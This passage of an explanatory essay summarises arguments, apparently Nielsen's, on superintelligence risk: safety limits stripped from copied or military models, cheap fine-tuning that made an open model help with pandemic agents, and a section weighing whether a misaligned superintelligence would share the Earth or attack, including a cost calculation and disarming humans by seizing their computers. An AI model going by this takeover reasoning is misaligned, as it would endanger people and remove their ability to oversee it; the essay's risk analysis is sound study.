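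An aligned superintelligence would refuse to help a cult. But armed forces would want machines without such limits, and others could remove the limits from models they had copied. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. So even if every developer knew how to align its machines, some machines would still help cause disasters. Nielsen adds that alignment research speeds up the arrival of superintelligence by making AI products more attractive to customers and governments.

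Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies can respond to problems as they arise. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, and they would have superintelligent help. Someone in 5000 BCE might have expected people with a thousand times as much destructive power to wipe each other out, but better institutions prevented it. Nielsen doubts that institutions can improve quickly enough this time and thinks some dangers may be much easier to create than to defend against.

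If recipes for ruin are real and cheap, then the more people who have superintelligence, the more likely it is that one of them will use a recipe. Keeping the technology in very few hands to prevent this makes rule by a few more likely. Nielsen thinks much better government might avoid both outcomes, but has no complete plan for achieving it.

Extinction would be permanent, but a collapse that left survivors might not be. They could rebuild, reach human-level AI again after some centuries and face the same choices.

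### Living with a misaligned machine

Even a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alone. The case for this starts from how species and groups with conflicting interests usually live together. Some help each other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents there instead of baby monkeys. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most ignore each other, as people ignore nearly all plankton.

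A more capable machine could destroy people more easily, but it could also more easily avoid them, for example by finding energy they don't use. On this view, greater ability does not in itself make conflict more likely.

Whether a machine attacks people as it becomes more capable depends on which falls faster, its losses from war or its losses from sharing the Earth with them. Suppose the machine loses 1 unit a year by sharing, and values each year 5% less than the one before. Its total loss from sharing forever is then about 20 units. If it would lose 50 units in a war, it keeps the peace. If it becomes ten times better at fighting and would lose only 5, it attacks. But if the same progress also cuts its loss from sharing to 0.1 units a year, it would lose only 2 in total by sharing, so it keeps the peace.

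The machine would give up less by sharing with people if it could get what it needed elsewhere, perhaps in space, but it would still give up a lot if it wanted the land, water and energy that people depend on. It would also consider the risk that people might one day build a rival superintelligence. It could remove that risk without killing anyone by taking away their computers.

Indifference can also be harmful. People have destroyed many rainforest species without wishing to harm them, because they wanted the land. A machine that gave people as little thought could do the same, and people would be safe only as long as its plans didn't require the places where they live.
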